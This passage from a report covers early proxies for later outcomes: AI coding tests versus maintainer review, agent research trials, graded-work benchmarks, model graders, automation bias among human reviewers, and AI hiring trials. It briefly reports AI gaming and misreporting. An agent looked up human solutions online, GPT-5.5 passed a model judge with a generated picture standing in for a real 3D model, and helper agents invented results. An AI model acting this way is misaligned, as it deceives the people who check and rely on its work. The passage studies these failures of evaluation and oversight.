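Several methods from 2026 try to relax the assumptions. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) is for cases where an unrecorded factor, like motivation in the job-training example, affects both the early and the late results. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) works with large numbers of imprecise early measures, and *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), a collaboration with the delivery company DoorDash, draws on a pool of past experiments. Organisations that use these methods still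 need to collect late outcomes. The workshop participants agreed that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments, but that a few can be enough to show whether it works. A lender that judges its models by missed payments in the first six months should therefore still follow some of its loans to the end, and do so again when it changes the model or the kind of borrower it lends to.

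## Experiments with AI models on machine-checked and judged work

Software tests are also early measures. They check within seconds whether code behaves as expected, but the software's maintainers may still reject code that passes. Much of the evidence that AI systems are good at programming comes from such tests. Researchers can measure how much the tests overstate the systems' ability by having people grade the same code.

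### The same code, graded twice

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made this comparison in August 2025. Its *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours, and they had written tests for their own solutions. METR gave the tasks to an AI agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands by itself. The model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and it couldn't see the tests.

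The agent's code passed all of a task's tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts, each at a different task, and judged that none was ready for the project to accept.

Eleven of those 15 had failed the tests, so only the other four show what the tests missed. One of the four didn't do its main job correctly. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each one, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the average task had taken a developer. The code that passed was therefore useful but unfinished. These are rough estimates from people who didn't maintain the projects, and four solutions is a very small sample.

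A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 past problems from open-source projects with tests that grade each solution automatically. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 of the problems, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025.

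Maintainers can disagree with each other, so METR also had them review 47 human-written solutions that the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with a gap of 35 points before the adjustment. Some rejected solutions only had poor style, but others didn't fix the problem or broke other parts of the program.

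The adjustment may be slightly unfair to the models, because a maintainer could have recognised an old human solution and approved it for that reason. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a developer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. But it probably helped the models by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault in all four of the passing solutions in its earlier study.

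Automatic tests and maintainers graded the same code, so differences in difficulty, length or training data can't explain the gap between their grades. The gap is strong evidence that automatic tests overstate how much of a model's code people can use as it stands. It is weaker evidence that models are worse at judged work, because the maintainers applied a stricter standard. Under that standard, the pass rate for human code also fell, from 100% to 68%.

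If the training claim is right, test scores should also rise faster than acceptance rates. They rose faster by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR counted only the models that led the benchmark when they were released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, acceptance appeared to rise faster than test scores. The gap between the grades is therefore well established for these models, but it is uncertain whether the gap is growing.

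### Passing without solving

A model can also pass a test without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. In METR's 2025 study, the agent sometimes found the human developer's solution on GitHub, where the projects keep their code, and METR excluded those attempts. Hiding the tests had prevented the agent from storing the expected answers, but not from looking up a solution.

Models may also have seen a benchmark's problems or solutions during training, which researchers call contamination. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) it described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommended a different one. The tests can still correctly determine whether each solution works, but they provide less information about how the model would do on a problem it hadn't seen.

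Contamination probably doesn't explain the gap METR found. Code from a model that had memorised the human solution should satisfy a maintainer about as often as the original did. If anything, memorised solutions would make the gap look smaller than it is on new problems.

### Research without an answer key

Most programming tasks come with a description of what the code should do, but open-ended research requires someone to decide which experiments are worth running and when to give up on an idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do this by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that the tabular data given to a model no longer resembles the data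 it was trained on.

Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8, one of the leading models in mid-2026, and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to rented processors. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as submissions to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

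The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers had to fix only one bug, in the software that ran the agents. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

Their decisions about the research were much worse. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on weak tests. It had 110 hours left, but used them on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing better experiments. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

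The papers were uninteresting, but Kirgis and colleagues looked for attempts to make them more appealing by hiding or misrepresenting results and found no significant ones. The agents dropped claims that their experiments didn't support, and the main agents caught five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misreported a result.

This pattern fits the training claim, since an agent can quickly find out whether its code runs but not whether an experiment is worth doing. But the result could have other explanations. Choosing a good experiment is also hard for people, and a model may have few examples to learn from because published papers rarely record abandoned ideas.

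The sample is also tiny. Even if agents could write an acceptable paper half the time, two rejections would still happen one time in four, so the low scores and detailed criticisms are more informative than the number of rejections. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team's leaders are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves rapidly, which could have influenced the study's design and interpretation.

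A repeat of one of the two experiments used GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. The new agent made many of the same mistakes, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days and used a more realistic dataset. This makes it less likely that the first model or its software caused the mistakes, but it doesn't add another research question.

Acceptance at a conference would be weak evidence too. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues note that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that got in.

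### Progress on work that people grade

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found that AI models made steady and fairly fast progress on work judged by people, which suggests that AI improvement isn't limited to work a program can check. They had more than 40 models do examples of text-based work described in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupational tasks. People with experience in the relevant job gave more than 17,000 ratings on a nine-point scale, where 7 meant that a manager would find the work at least minimally sufficient without any edits.

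In the second quarter of 2024, the leading models in the study (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Qwen 2 72B) reached this standard on about half of the tasks that take a person three or four hours. By the third quarter of 2025, the leading models, which then included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, reached it on about 65%. Success rates rose at a similar pace on short and long tasks.

The results by type of job don't follow checkability closely either. Across all the models, 56% of the work on computing and mathematical tasks reached the standard, compared with 66% for healthcare practitioners' tasks, 62% for community and social service, and 47% for law. If checkability were the main influence, the checkable fields should be near the top. But different people rated each field, perhaps by different standards, and the computing tasks may have been harder. The figures also combine old and new models, so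 they don't show which fields improved fastest.

Compared with METR's work on time horizons, these results seem to favour judged work even more, but the apparent advantage depends on how lenient the standard is. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Mertens and colleagues estimate that leading models in the second quarter of 2024 had a time horizon of about three hours on their tasks, when the work only had to be minimally sufficient. The figure was eight to 15 minutes on METR's research and software tasks, which have more definite answers. If the work has to be of average quality, the three-hour estimate falls to nine minutes.

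Time horizons can also exaggerate the speed of progress on judged work. Mertens and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.8 months, compared with four to seven months in METR's original study. On their tasks, the success rate fell only slowly as tasks got longer, so a small improvement in it increased the time horizon a lot. If a new model raised the success rate on a given task from 50% to 58%, the length of task it could complete 50% of the time would grow tenfold on their curve, but only roughly double on METR's steeper curve. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

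Their results are preliminary and cover only tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. Each task also came with all the information it required, which real work often doesn't. More importantly, the raters judged the work without seeing anyone use it. A teacher can tell whether a lesson plan seems reasonable but not how much pupils would learn from it. The ratings measure whether an experienced person finds the work acceptable, which is a proxy for whether it succeeds.

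Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a stricter benchmark, shows even faster recent progress. It consists of 240 projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, such as animations, floor plans and reports, which took the freelancers 29 hours on average. Three human evaluators compare each AI system's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators.

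When the index came out in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. On the leaderboard of 10 November, Fable 5.2 was at 41.3%, Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%, according to a Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Programming projects still often went wrong, while the successes included reports, logos and sound effects.

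Some of this progress came from better tools and larger budgets. The early systems could spend up to $30 per project, while Fable 5 could spend $150. The index leaves out work that takes a long time to evaluate, such as improving a website's position in search results, so it provides no evidence about tasks whose outcomes arrive late.

Even so, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI barely improves without an automatic check. It could still be true that AI improves faster on checked work. Skill may also carry over from checked tasks to judged ones, or developers may have found ways to check judged work automatically.

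### Rubrics and model graders

One way to check judged work automatically is with a rubric, a list of specific criteria with points for each. For a legal memo, lawyers might give three points for citing the right statute, two for identifying the deadline, three for answering the other side's best argument and two for being clear to the client. A second model, the grader, then marks which criteria each memo meets. A memo that meets all but the last gets eight points out of ten. Training can use this score as it would the result of a software test.

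A rubric replaces one broad judgement with several narrower ones. Some are almost questions of fact, such as whether a legal memo identifies the deadline, but others, such as whether the memo is clear, are still matters of opinion. People can also read and correct a rubric, which is much harder with a grader that has learned to predict human ratings. But a memo that cites the right statute and misapplies it still gets the three points for the citation, unless the lawyers who wrote the rubric included that mistake.

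METR's 2025 study treats it as an important open question whether model graders can reward good documentation and readable code as reliably as tests reward working code. If they can, the gap between the two grades may be temporary.

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, provides one of the clearest measurements of a model grader. The center, which developed the Remote Labor Index with Scale AI, built an automated judge that opens and inspects the files in the appropriate software and decides whether a client would accept the work. It set the judge's threshold so that the overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, then tried the judge on two newer models.

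| Model | Projects people accepted | Projects the judge accepted | Least possible share of the judge's acceptances that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 65% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 56% |

The last column assumes that the judge accepted every project that people accepted, so the real share may be higher. The judge was better at ranking the models, and its rank correlation with the human results was 0.90. It could therefore help people choose between models, but using it as a reward in training would have reinforced more unacceptable projects than acceptable ones.

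A floor-plan project shows how work can fool such a judge. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, which a designer would normally produce from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made a crude, misshapen 3D model and produced an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A grader has to open the 3D file and inspect it closely to notice this. The Center for AI Safety argues that current AI graders are weak at operating this kind of software, so they share the limitations of the systems they grade.

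Other graders have done better. *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark covering 44 occupations, has experts compare AI work with human work on tasks that take seven hours on average. OpenAI built an automated grader for it, which agreed with the experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. The gap is small, but an agreement rate doesn't show whether the errors consistently favour one kind of work.

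The agents in the research experiment also had a model grader, which was given only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it identified many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. One outside reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. Both papers were bad, so a grader that rejected everything would have had the same record as the model grader. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they therefore can't tell how good the model grader was.

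All of these graders were evaluating finished work. Training would be a harder test, because it reinforces whatever a grader wrongly accepts.

### Separating checkability from difficulty

Majumdar compares the best scores on benchmarks for code, maths, question answering and writing. On the maths benchmarks where the leading models score almost the same, the top scores are nearly perfect. Scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum. This could be because nobody can check writing automatically, but the comparison doesn't settle the training claim, because the writing tasks may also be harder, or the graders may disagree about what deserves full marks.

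A better test of "verifier's law" would start with two copies of one model and a set of programming tasks that have reliable tests. One copy would train on the test results. The other would make the same number of attempts at the same tasks but train on scores from human reviewers who couldn't see those results. Both copies would then attempt new tasks, graded by hidden tests and by experts who didn't know which copy had done the work. Any difference in improvement would come from the kind of check, because the tasks and the starting model were the same. Repeating the experiment with equal budgets instead of equal numbers of attempts would show how much the cost of checking matters.

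Researchers could measure how much training on machine-checked work carries over to judged work by training one copy of a model only on machine-checked code, leaving another copy unchanged, and asking lawyers to grade legal memos from both. They could also take a set of tasks that have no tests, write tests for a random half, train a model on all the tasks, and see whether it improved faster on the half with tests. Choosing at random would make the two halves similar in difficulty, length and amount of existing training data.

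None of the studies described here did any of this. METR isolated how the grader affects the score, but not how a check affects what a model learns. Kirgis and colleagues compared engineering with research judgement, which differ in much more than how well they can be checked.

Task length, the easiest of the other explanations to assess, is unlikely on its own to explain why models do better on some kinds of work than others. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between success and length in most fields, and on the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall as projects get longer. Training data is much harder to rule out. Leading developers don't publish all their training data, and code is both easy to test and plentiful online, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

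## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch errors

Doctors, loan officers and recruiters often have to approve or reject an AI system's output long before anyone can know whether it was right. Organisations rely on these reviewers to catch mistakes, but without knowing the outcome, reviewers can do so only if they notice something wrong with the output itself.

### Accepting a machine's wrong advice

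Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes Linda Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have.

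*Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest numbers from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 20% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

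This comparison of wrong advice with right advice doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without advice. Correct advice helped them a lot, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with none.

Some reviewers do better than the radiologists did. *Black Box Warning* also cites a study of automated heart-trace readings in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. These mistakes led to unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

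### Missing errors because they are rare

People are also more likely to miss things that they seldom see, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the original experiment, by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched artificial X-ray images of baggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of the images contained one as when 50% did. Targets are similarly rare in real screening. About three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

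*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains the pattern with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell targets from other items (sensitivity) from how much evidence they need before reporting one (the criterion). Rarity mainly changes the criterion. Suppose a screener catches 90% of targets and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless bags. With the same sensitivity but a stricter criterion, she might catch 65% and raise a false alarm on 1.5%.

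A screener who uses the stricter criterion may not be careless, because she makes fewer mistakes overall. Among 1,000 bags with ten targets, the lenient screener makes about 100 mistakes, of which 99 are false alarms and one is a missed target. The strict screener makes about 18, but three or four of them are missed targets. Her criterion is therefore the wrong choice if missing a target is more than about 34 times as bad as a false alarm, as it plainly is when the target is a bomb.

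Quick feedback can make this worse. A baggage screener who is told the answer after every bag mostly learns that she was right to report nothing, and she becomes more reluctant to report a target. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which the prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback. Kahneman and Klein's case for rapid feedback needs a qualification, because people who get feedback on mostly correct outputs also learn to expect no errors.

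Wandering attention may also contribute to missed errors. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering.

The participants in these experiments searched images, so the results are only indirect evidence about people reading AI-written reports. If the effect carries over, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as AI systems improve. Suppose they miss 30% of errors when a system gets 10% of outputs wrong, and 40% when it gets 1% wrong. In 1,000 outputs, they would miss four errors with the better system instead of 30, so it is still much safer. But they would also catch only six errors instead of 70 for the same amount of reading, which may no longer be worth paying for.

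### Physicians with a flawed assistant

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of automation bias in doctors who use a language model. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ordinary medical references and diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations, choosing subtle ones that a trained doctor should still be able to identify. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

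*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares doctors who received error-free recommendations with doctors who received flawed ones. Three doctors who didn't know which group a participant was in scored the quality of the reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group.

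These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they include the three cases without errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the flawed group's first-choice accuracy on the other three was about 62%. The doctors therefore still got most of the affected cases right, but they missed many errors that their training should have let them spot. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice.

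A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy on 72 doctors using ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, next to each recommendation, a traffic light whose colour reflected the average accuracy rating from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

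That is a useful improvement, but the trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light was responsible. The researchers also planted the errors themselves, and other models may spot planted errors more easily than the ones a model makes naturally, since models can share blind spots. In ordinary use, a green light on a mistake that all the models make could increase a doctor's confidence in it.

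A simpler remedy is to have reviewers form their own judgement before they see the system's output. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI system if they saw its suggestion first. Explanations from the system are a less reliable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that they don't consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

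### Screening applicants with biased recommendations

In the physician trial, doctors could have found the right answer wherever an error was planted. Hiring is harder to review because nobody knows at the time which applicant will do the job best. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to racially biased hiring recommendations. In the University of Washington experiment, 528 people recruited online screened applicants in 1,526 scenarios covering 16 occupations.

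In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two white candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates were equally qualified, as a separate group of raters had confirmed. All were men, and their names and membership of student and heritage groups signalled their race. The fifth candidate was unqualified, with experience for a different job. Anyone who avoided him therefore had to pick two people from one racial group and only one from the other.

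Participants first chose without advice, then saw simulated AI recommendations with no, moderate or severe bias. The moderate level came from the preferences of real language models.

| Candidates the AI recommended | High-status jobs: people favoured white candidates | Low-status jobs: people favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| One white and one non-white | 49% | 54% |
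| White about three-quarters of the time | 75% | 70% |
| Only white | 90% | 85% |
| Non-white about three-quarters of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white | 9% | 14% |

With moderate bias, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. They resisted severe bias slightly more, but still followed it 85% to 91% of the time, whichever group it favoured. These percentages are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

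Doubting the AI's recommendations did little to reduce their influence. For high-status jobs, participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates when the AI recommended only non-white candidates than when they had no advice.

Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test before the screening. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use it in bias training. People who took it first were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and the analysis didn't find that the test changed how closely people followed the AI. The test may have changed which candidates people preferred without making them better at reviewing.

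The participants weren't professional recruiters making decisions with real consequences. The researchers also had to discard 15% of the original scenarios because participants chose the unqualified candidate, and others because of a mistake in how often some recommendations appeared.

The size of the effect also depends on the candidates being equally good. Using a recommendation to break a tie is reasonable, and no single choice in this experiment was wrong. The bias existed only in the pattern across many scenarios, which a person reviewing one shortlist at a time can't see. Someone who counted the AI's recommendations by race would have found the severe bias after a few shortlists, so counting outputs catches this kind of fault better than asking more people to approve them.

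### Having something to check against

Reviewers can check an output against an independent standard, such as a textbook or an answer key. Without one, they can judge whether the output seems plausible, but language models write plausible text even when they are wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to an AI system when its outputs are harder to verify independently.

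Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, plus four administrators and a student, for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*. The teachers mostly handed over work they could check against something outside the model. Nine accepted AI drafts or more substantial help with lesson plans, which they could compare with the syllabus. None accepted AI-drafted learning objectives, because those were the standard they used to judge the rest of the lesson. Eleven didn't use AI to encourage or emotionally support students, which depends on knowing the student.

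One computer science teacher asked an AI to write a test paper, and only three or four of the 12 questions matched the textbook. The others may have been good questions on the subject, so a reviewer without the book could have approved all 12. The teacher kept using AI to write tests but compared each one with the textbook.

Teachers also needed to understand the standard. A science teacher who used AI to help prepare an unfamiliar topic failed twice to teach it, and succeeded only after going back to the textbook. Another warned that AI can present incorrect material in a polished structure, and that a teacher who doesn't know the subject would pass it on. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) found a similar problem in a pilot with second-year medical students, who couldn't reliably tell whether a chatbot's influence was helpful or harmful.

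The teachers' choices didn't depend only on whether they could check the AI's output. Several government-school teachers had answer keys but still wouldn't let AI mark quizzes, because students expected to see evidence of the teacher's own effort. Time also mattered. One teacher, with classes of 50 to 70 pupils, expected colleagues with a backlog of lessons to stop considering whether AI's effects were good or bad.

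These interviews record what teachers say they do but don't measure how many errors they catch. A textbook is only a proxy for what students should learn, and a question can match it and still be badly written. The physician trial suggests that access to a standard doesn't ensure that reviewers catch errors, since those doctors could consult medical references and still missed some. A more direct test would be to plant mistakes in AI-written questions, give the textbook to a random half of the reviewers, and compare how many mistakes each half found.

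### Planted test cases

Airports can measure how well baggage screeners detect threats, without waiting for real ones, by using threat image projection. The system inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or explosive into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately shows that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that many countries require airports to use these systems, and that they help to identify screeners who perform poorly. Screeners who fall below a monthly standard may have to take further training.

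The same method could estimate how many errors a reviewer of AI outputs misses. Suppose she finds 70 of 100 planted errors and 14 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 14 / 0.7 = 20 real errors, and she missed about six. But if she finds only 40% of real errors, there were 35 and she missed 21. The estimate depends on how realistic the planted errors are. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that some projected images look wrong or show unlikely situations, which could make the system less effective.

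Planted cases may also help people find real targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in two versions of a task. In the ordinary version, they saw 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, and received no feedback. The other version added 50 displays and gave feedback after each of them. For half of the students, the added displays all contained a T and were scattered among the rest. For the other students, the added displays came in a block and half contained a T. Both additions improved detection on the original displays, with no significant increase in false alarms.

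*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce the prevalence effect, including slowing people down and having them work in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms.

In a later experiment, Becker and colleagues had people search for both Ts and Os, and the benefit was greatest for whichever letter appeared more often in the planted displays. Another experiment suggested that planted cases work by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the gain. If so, an organisation has to plant a lot of them. The scattered displays added 20% to the students' work and raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. Planted cases may also not be the best use of that extra time, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding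 them was no more sensitive than having two people screen each scan.

The organisation also needs to know the answers to the cases it plants. It can give a recruiter a résumé without a required licence and see whether she notices, but it can't plant an applicant who will turn out to be bad at the job. The hiring experiment used the unqualified fifth candidate as a test of the easier kind. Everyone in the scenarios the researchers analysed had passed it, and they still followed the biased recommendations.

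### What an approval is worth

A reviewer's approval tells us something only if she approves right outputs more often than wrong ones. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, a the share of right outputs she approves, and m the share of wrong outputs she approves. The share of approved outputs that are wrong is then

e × m / (e × m + (1 − e) × a)

Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer approves 98% of the right ones. If she also approves 30% of the wrong ones, her review lowers the error rate among approved outputs from 5% to 1.6%. If she approves 95% of the wrong ones, the rate falls only to 4.9%.

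Counting rejections won't show which of these is happening. The better reviewer rejects 5.4% of outputs, but someone who rejected 5.4% at random would look equally diligent and leave the error rate among approved outputs at 5%. A low rejection rate is also ambiguous because the system may be very accurate or the reviewer may not be reading the outputs. Planted errors or a second, independent review of a random sample can distinguish these cases.

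Review is most likely to help when the reviewer has evidence the system lacked, or a standard she can apply herself. A caseworker who sees a benefit decision without the records behind it has neither. Reviewers also need a reason to make the effort. According to Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's *Delegation and Verification under AI* (2026), workers who bear few of the consequences of errors may rationally stop checking.

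When the outcome is not yet known, even a conscientious reviewer can only make another prediction, which may be worse than the system's. In the bail study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. An organisation can test whether its own reviewers do better by having them record a judgement before they see the system's output, then checking which was right in cases of disagreement once the outcomes are known. This test can't assess cases where both the reviewer and the system reject an applicant, because there will be no outcome to check.

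## Hiring tools in field trials and company records

An employer knows within days how a candidate's interview went, within weeks or months whether the person turned up for work, and perhaps only after a year whether they are good at the job. Studies of AI hiring tools stop at different points in this process, and few get as far as measuring job performance. The people a tool picks may interview well without being good at the job.

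### From interview to promotion

| Outcome | When an employer usually learns it | Who or what decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Interview result | The same day to a few days later | The interviewer, or someone who reviews the interview |
| Job offer | Days to weeks after the interview | A recruiter or hiring manager |
| Starting the job | Weeks to months after the offer | The applicant, and any checks the employer makes |
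| Staying for a month | One month after the start | The worker and the employer |
| Performance | Months to a year after the start | Sales or output records, or a supervisor's rating |
| Promotion | Usually years after the start | A manager |

Most of these waiting times are rough estimates for ordinary jobs. The earliest outcomes are mostly someone's opinion of the applicant. Later outcomes are closer to what the employer wants, but they cover fewer people and also depend on training, pay and luck. An employer that judges a tool by its job offers is using those offers as a surrogate for the later outcomes.

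### An AI interviewer for call-centre jobs

In the largest trial, Jabarian and Henkel (*Voice AI in Firms*, 2026) tested an AI voice agent that interviews job applicants by phone. They followed applicants from the interview to one month in the job, and the paper's latest version adds data on productivity. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that received about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines in spring 2025. The trial randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human interviewer, the AI interviewer, or a choice between the two. Applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to get a job offer than those in the human group. More of them also started work and stayed for a month, and those hired were no less productive.

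Human recruiters still made every hiring decision, after reviewing the recording and transcript of each interview and the applicant's score on a standardised test. The trial therefore shows that an AI system can collect useful information for a recruiter, but it provides no evidence about letting the system decide whom to hire. Such evidence is scarce in general. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, reviewed 40 works on AI recruitment and found none that established that an AI system could safely make the final decision, though they warn that the 40 are not a representative sample.

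Jabarian and Henkel's August 2025 version of *Voice AI in Firms* reports how many people reached each step, out of 13,557 applications in the human group and 40,103 in the AI group. Dividing each count by the previous one shows where the two groups diverged.

| Step | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer, as a share of applications | 8.7% | 9.7% |
| Accepted, as a share of offers | 94% | 92% |
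| Started work, as a share of acceptances | 69% | 74% |
| Still employed after a month, as a share of starters | 82% | 82% |

Applicants in the AI group were more likely to get an offer and, after accepting one, to start work. Among people who started, both groups were equally likely to last a month. The 17% increase in one-month retention in the 2025 version counts all applicants, so it comes entirely from the larger number who started. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports a 6% retention advantage among people who accepted an offer and started work, but in the paper that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.

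More generous scoring by recruiters can't on its own explain why more applicants in the AI group started work. Recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted, and they gave those applicants higher scores, mostly by moving people from low to medium. They may have been more generous to applicants they hadn't interviewed themselves. But if they had only relaxed their standards, the extra offers should have gone to weaker applicants. For every 1,000 applications, the AI group had about ten more offers than the human group and about ten more people who started work. In the human group, only 65% of offers led to a start, so ten extra offers of the usual quality would have produced six or seven extra starters.

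Better information is a plausible explanation. The interview guide listed 14 topics, and the AI covered an average of 6.8, compared with 5.5 for human recruiters. The AI covered at least ten in half of its interviews, while recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. Some topics concerned the job, such as shifts and commuting, so applicants may also have had a better idea of what they were accepting. The firm says many people accept an offer but miss the training or fail a client's checks. The trial can't separate the effects of better choices by recruiters from those of better-informed choices by applicants.

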